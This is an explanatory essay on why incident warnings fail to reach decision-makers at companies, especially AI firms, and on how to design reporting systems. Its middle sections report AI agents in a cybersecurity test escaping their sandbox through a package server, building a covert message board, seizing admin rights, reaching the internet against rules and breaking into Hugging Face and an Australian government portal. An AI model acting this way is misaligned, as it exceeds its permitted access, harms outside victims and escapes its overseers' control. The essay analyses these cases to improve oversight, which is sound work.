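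An AI company could create the same problem with a launch checklist. Suppose two reviewers must read 2,000 flagged transcripts in a week, at six minutes each. That would take 200 hours, but they have only 80 between them. If the form has only a box for "all transcripts reviewed", they have to tick it falsely or hold up the launch. If it had a space for the number of transcripts read, they could write 800, and the executives would learn that the reviewers needed more time or colleagues.

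### What lawyers keep out of writing

A company's lawyers have their own reason to change a report, because it could become evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. If an engineer writes "we have known about this server since March", an injured customer's lawyer may use that sentence to argue that the company was careless. The company's own lawyers may therefore advise staff to phone instead of write, avoid speculating about causes, and send reports to as few people as possible.

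Company lawyers may also try to bring an investigation under legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege can protect what employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so an opponent in a lawsuit could still ask for network logs.

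The case for privilege is that it allows a candid investigation. Without it, a company might avoid asking who set up the package server, and the engineer might avoid answering. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can later waive it and give her answers to a prosecutor, so a well-advised engineer may still be careful what she tells its lawyers.

Privilege can also stop a company from learning from an incident. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often limited contact between outside investigators and the company's own technical staff, and told investigators not to recommend improvements. In extreme cases, lawyers asked for no written report. Court decisions encourage this caution. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside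 firm's report on a data breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report widely, so lawyers who want to protect future reports have a reason to keep them from the engineers who could use them.

Suppose a written account of the sandbox leak has a 5% chance of adding $4 million to the cost of a lawsuit, an expected cost of $200,000. Suppose also that a second leak has a 20% chance of happening and would cost $3 million, and that engineers who read the account would prevent it, an expected saving of $600,000. The company should want the account in writing, but a legal department responsible only for lawsuits would consider only the $200,000 cost.

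Insurers could give companies a reason to write incidents down. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim about an AI system. A company that refused to write anything down could then lose its payout. However, a company's opponents in court might still try to obtain a report written for its insurer. The paper also recommends that governments clarify who is liable for AI incidents and make voluntary reporting easier. Several of its authors work in insurance and would benefit from better incident data.

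### What subordinates learn from the person at the top

Managers decide what to forward partly by predicting how the person above them will react, so an executive's behaviour can affect every layer at once. If serious reports pass through four managers who each forward 80% of those they receive, 41% reach the executive. If the managers have seen her lose her temper and each forward only 70%, the share falls to 24%. She will see fewer serious reports and may conclude that safety has improved.

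Eterno and Silverman describe CompStat meetings in which senior police officers berated commanders in front of their colleagues. Commanders who watch this learn to report lower crime figures. Members of NASA's debris team told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they expected ridicule from peers and managers if they questioned the safety of the mission. Managers later insisted that engineers had a duty to raise safety concerns, but during the flight they had asked who wanted pictures of the shuttle instead of whether the pictures were worth having.

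Executives who say "bring me solutions, not problems" usually want to discourage idle complaints, but staff are least likely to have solutions for the worst problems. Suppose staff know how to fix 90% of trivial incidents but only 30% of serious ones. If they report only what they can fix, the executive won't hear about 10% of the trivial incidents and 70% of the serious ones.

Ham reasoned in a similar way about Columbia. She told her team that not much could be done about damage during the flight, and notes obtained by the board list this as a reason for dropping the request for pictures. Photo analysts had asked for the pictures on the second day of the flight. NASA later found, in a study for the board, that a second shuttle might have rescued the crew if managers had established before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic.

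An executive can also listen politely and then do nothing. In 2012, Helman told the supervisors under her in Phoenix to speak up if she ever asked them to break a rule. The following year, a program analyst objected that it was unfair to celebrate shorter waits while veterans spent weeks on a list before anyone made them an appointment. Eight days later, participants in an ethics meeting agreed that the announcement had left out important information and recommended telling staff how many people were on the list. Management did not publish the number, on the grounds that some clinics were still introducing the list. The analyst had used a proper channel and was right, but colleagues who saw the outcome had little reason to complain themselves.

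## What happened to internal warnings at AI companies

The public record of internal warnings at AI companies is short, and most of it dates from 2026 and concerns OpenAI. It consists of one long company report, some messages that reporters have seen, testimony to a parliament, and what current and former employees have told journalists, usually anonymously. The company report is most reliable on dates, which staff can take from logs, and least reliable on blame. The messages show what somebody wrote, but whoever shared them chose which ones to share. Anonymous employees may know things that nobody wrote down, but readers can't tell what those employees stand to gain.

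### Before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, including what its staff had noticed beforehand.

The agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, much as in the invented case. From 12 May, agents in training left each other notes on this server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around then, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not name the team or say what it did next.

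The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI's own wording shows only that one team knew, and leaves open whether anyone who could have stopped the training heard about it. The team may have told nobody, told a manager who let the matter drop, or filed a report that was graded as minor in triage. It may also have taken the behaviour for an ordinary nuisance, since OpenAI says it constantly works to stop models from finding unintended ways to score well.

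On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something inside its research network was probing other machines for a way in. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. They found that agents in the test were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not say who received it.

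Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. "Missed" does not quite fit June, because responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but seem to have misjudged how much it mattered. One innocent explanation is that a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce attacks, so traffic that would be alarming elsewhere could look like the test working. Responders also did not know how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package server a day before the alert, and OpenAI's account suggests that responders learned this only in July.

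The server failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and took it offline. By 6 July OpenAI had a rebuilt server in service. It also told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

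OpenAI's responders had found the message board nine days earlier, but the finding either did not reach the leaders who needed it or reached them in a form they did not take in. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers told another company about the software flaw within about a day. A flaw in a commercial product has an obvious owner and a familiar procedure, which agents passing notes to one another did not have. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. Staff repaired the server and let the same kind of agents back onto it. On 8 July the agents reached the internet again and built a new message board.

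OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. The people who sent that letter probably didn't know that OpenAI's own agents were responsible, but the letter is not evidence of what the team in May had understood. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the test.

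On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside site. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. The company did not know what its agents had done until a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

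| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What followed | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Not public | Cannot be determined |
| 27 June | Responders linked the alert to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Failure to see the significance |
| 5–6 July | Responders knew that agents had taken over the server, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Staff rebuilt the server and tests resumed | Misrouting |
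| 19–20 July | Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face | The information got through |

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that internal warnings were suppressed, but this is weak evidence that none were, because OpenAI wrote the account while expecting legal trouble. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had already told it to preserve documents. OpenAI's outside experts were working for its lawyers, which can help keep an investigation privileged. The account names no employee, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

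OpenAI's admissions about May and June deserve more trust than the rest of its account, because they make the company look worse and it could have left them out. No one outside the company has publicly checked them, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The best evidence would be any notes the team made in May and the responders' ticket from June, including whether they closed it.

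OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but in June an alert came two weeks before the breach, and the test continued. OpenAI now also expects paged staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This change bears more directly on what went wrong in June, because the responders had established that their alert was real and the new rule would have called for a pause.

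### Warnings that executives received

In the Hugging Face case, the leaders did not know what their subordinates knew. In two newspaper accounts, employees say they did tell the people in charge and that little changed.

Two OpenAI employees sent emails about poor monitoring months before the attack, and top executives replied by citing the release schedule, according to a September 2026 New York Times story republished by DT Next. The Times saw messages in which the employees raised the concern, but it is less clear whether its reporters also read the replies or relied on the employees' description of them. The claim that no further security measures followed comes only from the employees, who were anonymous.

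OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The article does not quote him denying the exchange. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

If the account is accurate, the employees' report reached the right people, who read it and decided that the release date mattered more. That decision may not have looked reckless at the time, because the employees were warning about a missing control rather than an event, and the harm that might follow was a matter of opinion. The remedy is therefore not a better reporting channel, which would have delivered the same warning to the same executives.

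"Top executives" may not include Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised worries about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed each one or acted on it too slowly. Acting too slowly is a milder charge than ignoring the worries, and it implies that OpenAI did act on some of them.

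Patrick Wardle, a software analyst outside the company, described a similar experience. He told the Times that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT had stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports, and that it reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. An employee with the right contacts could presumably do the same, but a new engineer without them has to depend on the official channel.

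Reuters, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported in November 2026 that the complaints went back much further (NDTV carried the story as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

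Three of the sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, and that employees often modified those tools without always testing the changes. This problem is much closer to what failed in July. But the story does not establish that anyone had warned the board about sandboxes in particular, so there is little basis for saying that the directors had been told about the weakness behind the Hugging Face attack.

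OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories. One source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. If so, the largest known response came the month after the attack, rather than soon after any of the warnings. Management may not have listened, as the complaint says, or it may have considered the warnings, judged the risk small, and then learned otherwise.

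Five sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, provided they did not hear the claim from each other. Hindsight also biases accounts, because people remember the colleagues who predicted a breach but rarely tell reporters about warnings that came to nothing.

### The 2023 break-in and two sets of dismissals

An earlier incident at OpenAI led to a dispute even though executives told the board quickly. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times story based on two unnamed sources, reports that executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers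 or partners and they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

There was little or no suppression of the event inside OpenAI, but management and an employee disagreed about how serious it was. The employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing harm from future AI systems, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. According to Reuters, he called OpenAI "China's leading AI lab" in the memo's title. The board had now heard about the weakness from both management and Aschenbrenner. Neither newspaper describes what the directors did with the memo.

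OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. OpenAI replied that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure. It also said it had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before he joined.

A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face investigation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). The three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to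 outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

Named people made these claims publicly, which makes them easier to test than anonymous ones, but neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a confidentiality rule that somebody did break and still enforce it more strictly against a critic than against anyone else.

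In both disputes, the stated offence was sharing information outside the company, not reporting an incident inside it. An engineer who only wants to report a leaking sandbox to her team lead may see no connection. But she might also be unsure which disclosures are allowed, especially if she investigates incidents with outsiders. In an open letter, the three wrote that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking up. They are not neutral witnesses, though they know those colleagues better than outsiders do.

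### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026 (US time), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email during a routine check of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The prime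 minister's office and the government's AI and cybersecurity bodies found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| Stage | Time taken | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to internal record | About 8 weeks | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Internal record to email | About 4 weeks | OpenAI's security team, and perhaps others at the company |
| Email to prime minister's office | 9 days | Services Australia |

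For the first eight weeks, the problem appears to have gone undetected, because OpenAI went looking only after the Hugging Face case. The last nine days show that information also moves slowly up a government agency, even one with no product launch to protect.

OpenAI knew about the hacks four weeks before the Australian government did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response had not been good enough. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said he thought that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

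The email supports him to some extent. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". It also disclosed that the model had read internal files and created one of its own, but it reads like a note from a helpful researcher reporting a flaw in somebody's website. Services Australia first treated it that way, and its head of cybersecurity told colleagues that his team was looking into "a potential vulnerability". If the subject line had said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system, people in both organisations would probably have passed the message on faster.

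Kwon's explanation accounts for the choice of recipient better than for the delay, because people who see a technical problem can still write to their counterparts the next day. He partly explained the delay when he said that the company had learned to inform others "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). This suggests that staff had been waiting to understand the event, but outsiders cannot distinguish such waiting from stalling.

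A comparison with the Hugging Face case gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had the name of OpenAI's server in its records, so it would very likely have found out anyway. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing, so OpenAI was under no such pressure to tell it. This pattern fits self-interest, but it would also be expected if the Hugging Face case was an emergency and the Services Australia case was one entry in a review of billions of runs.

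It is unclear what senior executives had been told before 10 September. Kwon said "I think" when he described how staff had seen the matter, so he may have been reconstructing their reasoning afterwards, and press accounts of his testimony do not establish when he or Altman first heard about it. OpenAI says teams reported regularly to executives throughout the response to the Hugging Face attack. It would be a little surprising if an agent's intrusion into a foreign government's health system never came up, but that is a guess. OpenAI's technical report was published on 26 August, two weeks after the security team recorded the Medicare incident. It does not mention the incident, but this proves little because the report covers a different attack.

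It is also more comfortable for a senior executive to tell a parliament that staff misread an incident than to say that executives decided to wait. The hospital administrators had a similar reason to attribute missing incident reports to misunderstanding rather than fear. An email showing who at OpenAI learned of the break-in in August, and what they replied, would do more than another apology to establish what happened.

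Kwon said that OpenAI had since taken no more than 48 hours to alert the New South Wales government to another hack. That suggests the company could have moved much faster in August, though by October the prime minister's anger had given it more reason to act quickly.

### How Anthropic, Google and Meta found their own incidents

Models from several AI companies, including OpenAI, attacked real systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Axios reported that Meta made a similar admission within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. By the end of September, the New York Times had reported that systems from Anthropic, Meta and Google had attacked other computers without their makers' knowledge.

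If that is right, the companies that built these systems did not learn of the attacks when they happened. They did at least some of their searching after OpenAI's case became public. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

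Companies may also have disclosed incidents because staying silent had become riskier. Before 21 July, a company that admitted its model had hacked somebody would have faced the press attention alone. By the time Anthropic became the second to do so nine days later, journalists and regulators were asking every developer whether its models had done the same. This would be a mild form of unravelling. No public evidence shows that Anthropic, Meta or Google held back an incident they already knew about, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether a company had just discovered an incident or had just decided to disclose it.

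Orr also told the hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". He was describing what a competitor should have done, in front of that competitor's customers, and Anthropic did not have to show that it could act that quickly. A fair comparison would need the dates when each company first recorded each incident internally and when it told the victim. Both dates are public in OpenAI's Medicare case, which is unusual, and one of them came out only because a senator asked for the documents.

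Very little is public about what employees at the other three companies had warned of beforehand. The press accounts describe what the models did but not who inside the companies had expected it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research group and often criticises the company, told the Times that this was partly an OpenAI problem because of its poor security, but that the other companies were not much better.

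### The warnings that never become public

OpenAI has the largest known number of such incidents, according to the Times. This may be because it has the worst controls, as Kokotajlo thinks, but it may also have looked harder or have more employees willing to talk to reporters. Its review covered billions of runs going back to November 2025. Anthropic's covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, but a run and a transcript may not be the same amount of activity, so the two searches are hard to compare. Error counts were also hard to interpret in hospital units, where the units that discussed mistakes openly had the most errors on record.

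Ignored warnings are even harder to count, because warnings tend to become public when they fail. Suppose one company receives 200 serious warnings in a year and ignores ten of them, while another receives 20 and also ignores ten. If reporters hear only about ignored warnings, both companies produce ten stories, though the first ignored 5% and the second ignored half. Telling them apart would also require counting the warnings each company acted on.

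A marketing agency's survey put the share of AI workers who had stayed silent at 82%. That figure isn't usable as evidence. A marketing agency benefits from a striking result whether or not it is accurate, and there is no public list of AI workers from which to draw a random sample. People with a grievance are also more likely to respond, so even an honest survey of volunteers could produce a figure that is far too high.

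Most of what is known comes from companies with lawsuits to worry about, or from people who believe their company let them down. An engineer whose warning led to a quiet fix within a week has little reason to contact a newspaper, and her confidentiality agreement probably forbids it. Incidents that a team successfully concealed don't appear in any account either. The Medicare break-in might also have stayed unknown. OpenAI found it during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face was the first to disclose publicly.

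## Designing the reporting system

A company can learn of its own incidents more reliably by changing who handles incident reports and how it treats the people who file them. Most of these changes correct one distortion but risk worsening another. For example, a promise not to punish reporters should bring in more reports, but it doesn't make them accurate.

### Protecting people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other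 airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report events that endangered a flight or could have. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds the system, but NASA runs it because NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them against anyone. If it learns of her mistake from another source, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine or suspend her if she meets these conditions:

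- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unfit for the job.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She filed her report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day she should have become aware of it.

If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still on it.

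This waiver gives people a reason to report a mistake even if they expect nothing to come of the report, because it protects them if the FAA discovers the mistake anyway. A promise not to punish people who report would, alone, only remove a deterrent.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. But some people probably file mainly to get the waiver, and anyone who broke a rule on purpose has a reason to say it was unintentional. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

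The FAA's conditions are one version of a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report, while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, reports that aviation organisations that had tried to draw this line judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If so, a company can protect most people who report incidents and still punish culpable actions.

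It is harder to convince staff that the line between what is punished and what is not will stay where it is. New Zealand's aviation regulator decided to pass information from safety investigations to its enforcement staff only in cases of recklessness, not ordinary negligence. It admitted that it could not fully convince the industry of this while the law still allowed it to act against negligence.

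In the invented company, the engineer's misconfigured package server would count as an honest mistake. If her team lead had told her to skip a required sandbox test to save a day, or had cut the upload from her report knowing that it mattered, that would be a deliberate violation.

Denmark changed its aviation law in August 2001, after the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on television what stopped his members from reporting. The new law gave controllers immunity from punishment if they reported an event within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. It also barred officials from disclosing reports. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network.

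That comparison overstates the change. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Reports of that kind roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

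Immunity may explain only part of even these smaller increases. Denmark also made reporting compulsory and confidential when it introduced immunity, and the controllers' employer set up a new department that told people who filed reports what it had concluded about each event. These figures don't show how much each change contributed. An AI company could copy most of these measures without knowing which ones worked, but it can't make disclosing a report a crime or stop a court from demanding one.

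The rise in Danish reports mostly reflects a greater willingness to report, since flying in Denmark presumably did not become three times as dangerous in a year. Voluntary reports can't show how often incidents happen, because the count also depends on how many people take part. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' share of ASRS reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after they got their own voluntary programme, which sent copies of reports to NASA.

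A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to an American business-aviation programme declined during 2025. According to the aviation news service AIN (2025), the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) suggested several causes, including better safety and seasonal weather, but cautioned that fewer employees might be taking part. ACSF (2026) later concluded that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. An AI company can also use its reports to find where risk is concentrated, but if it pays a bonus for a low count, it will give staff the same reason to stay silent as a bonus for injury-free months does.

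### Giving reporters cover

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but an AI team may have only six members. In the invented case, only one person saw the odd traffic, so even if her name is deleted from the report, her team lead can guess who reported it once investigators arrive.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) proposes that an organisation should also investigate some people whom nobody has reported. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 teams include someone who has filed a report. If the company investigates only those 10, every team lead who sees investigators knows that someone on the team reported. If it also investigates 20% of the other 90 teams, it investigates 28 in all, and the chance that an investigated team includes a reporter falls from 100% to 36%.

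The extra investigations also weaken threats. A manager might threaten to punish his whole team if investigators ever come. If they come only after a report, staff can avoid punishment by staying silent, and he never has to carry out the threat. With random investigations, he would have to punish a silent team 20% of the time, which would hurt his own interests and show staff that staying silent doesn't protect them.

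The company in this example pays for 18 extra investigations to protect 10 reporters. It could halve the cost by investigating only half of the reported teams and 10% of the others. Five of the 14 investigations would then follow a report, so the chance that an investigated team had been reported would still be 36%. In the model, willingness to report depends on the ratio between the two rates, here five to one, and not on how high they are. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore advise organisations to find a ratio at which people report and then raise both rates together. An AI company could hardly ignore half of its serious reports, so it would have to pay to investigate more teams with no report.

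Cover only works if investigators do not reveal who made the report. If they ask about the package server, the team lead will know what the report said and probably who wrote it. They would need to ask every team for the same records, such as a month of outbound network traffic. Cover also protects people who make false accusations. The model includes such people, and its authors worry that protecting whistleblowers could empower false accusers.

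A similar idea has worked in a field experiment, though it was tested on a survey and not on investigations. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) phoned 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether the workers' direct supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. For some workers, chosen at random, the survey recorded their answers as given. For others, it automatically recorded a random subset of responses as complaints, whatever the worker had said. If a supervisor ever saw a complaint, the worker could plausibly blame the survey.

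| Type of complaint | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with automatic complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The researchers also tried making small talk to build rapport, and not asking workers to name their team and supervisor. Neither significantly increased reporting. Workers seem to have cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about how much identifying detail the survey collected.

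A company can still estimate the true rate from such data. Suppose the survey turns one in five "no" answers into a complaint, and 24% of all recorded answers are complaints. The estimated true rate is 5%, because the survey would turn a fifth of the other 95% into complaints, adding 19 percentage points. But only about one in five recorded complaints is genuine, so no single complaint would justify disciplining a supervisor.

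Boudreau and colleagues also found that only 8% of teams with at least one sexually harassed worker had a second. A company that waited for two complaints before acting would therefore miss most cases. Similarly, an AI company that required a second witness before opening an incident would have discarded the engineer's note.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to AI incidents. The researchers could not check whether the additional complaints were true, and reporting a supervisor's harassment is more personal than reporting a sandbox leak. An engineer who can attach a log also needs less courage than a worker whose only evidence is her own account. The experiment is most relevant to complaints that accuse a manager, such as a complaint that a team lead removed mention of an upload from a report.

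### Making exaggeration less rewarding

Giving reporters immunity or confidentiality gives a team no reason to stop calling minor events critical. There is much less evidence for the measures that might discourage this exaggeration.

A company can have someone with no stake in the result assign severity ratings. She should have no role in launches and no claim on the engineers or chips that a high rating frees up. Her ratings can be more informative than the team's because she is less biased, as in the cheap-talk model. But she has to see the logs herself, because the team's summary would tell her only what the team chose to include.

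Dafny's finding that hospitals changed the diagnoses they recorded when prices changed is indirect evidence for having an independent person rate incidents. A clerk with no interest in the hospital's income would presumably have had less reason to change them, but Dafny did not test this. An independent rater can also become biased if her department grows whenever serious incidents become more frequent. The company could avoid that by giving her department a fixed annual budget.

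Written criteria leave less room for argument, but people adjust the facts to fit them. Some New York police officers reportedly did this with the value of stolen goods, and VA schedulers did it with appointment dates. In both cases, the criterion depended on information that staff with a stake in the result supplied themselves. Criteria based on logged facts, such as whether a file left the company's network, are harder to manipulate. These failures are evidence about which criteria to avoid, but they don't prove that log-based criteria would work well.

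The criteria should also cover incidents where some facts are still unknown. If an unidentified file counts as harmless by default, a team that wants to avoid extra work has no reason to open it, and the same is true of a team that wants more staff if the file counts as serious. The company could treat the file as serious for two days and have someone outside the team open it in that time.

A company could reduce the incentive to exaggerate incidents by lending emergency resources briefly, then reviewing the case before extending them. Suppose a team can get two extra engineers for a year, or about 100 weeks of work, by exaggerating an incident. If the company instead lends the engineers for two weeks before the review, the team is sure of only four weeks of work. If the review catches 70% of exaggerated cases, the expected gain from exaggerating falls from 100 weeks to about 33. Teams facing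 real danger still get help immediately, but a mistaken review could take engineers away from a team whose problem needs months to fix. The case for temporary resources rests on reasoning alone.

A company should punish only people who knew that what they reported was false. If it punished every false alarm, an engineer who saw a 20% chance that an uploaded file contained customer data would face an 80% chance of punishment for reporting it, so she would probably keep quiet. New Zealand draws the line in this way, since reporters there can lose their protection if they supply false information. That shows a regulator can write such a rule, but not that the rule reduces exaggeration. It is hard to prove what someone knew, so the threat of punishment may be weak. The company can strengthen it a little by asking reporters to attach the log and say how sure they are, which makes it harder for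 them to claim later that they didn't mean "critical" literally.

### Routes round the line manager

An independent rater can't grade a report that a manager has held back, so a company also needs a channel that bypasses managers. California now requires the largest developers to have a similar channel, though for a narrow set of concerns.

California's *SB 53* requires these developers to let certain employees report internally and anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. According to the National Law Review, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. It must also send a summary every quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom the report implicates.

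The law would do little for the engineer in the invented case. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the act, but "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing risk, have additional protection. The anonymous channel is also for covered employees, and someone who maintains package servers might not be one. An unidentified file on a public website is also hardly a catastrophic risk. Even if her report qualified, a quarterly summary could easily reach the directors after the launch, which is nine days away.

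The European Union relies mainly on its general 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to an authority. The directive protects reports about breaches of the law, so an event that broke only a company's own sandbox rules could fall outside it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publishing the whistleblower policy and telling workers about it every year as examples of a healthy risk culture.

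Companies can go further than either law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored nine developers' whistleblowing policies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It gave each policy a score from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. The table gives the July 2026 scores of the four highest-rated companies and their overall scores from late 2025.

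| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |
| Reporting channels | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
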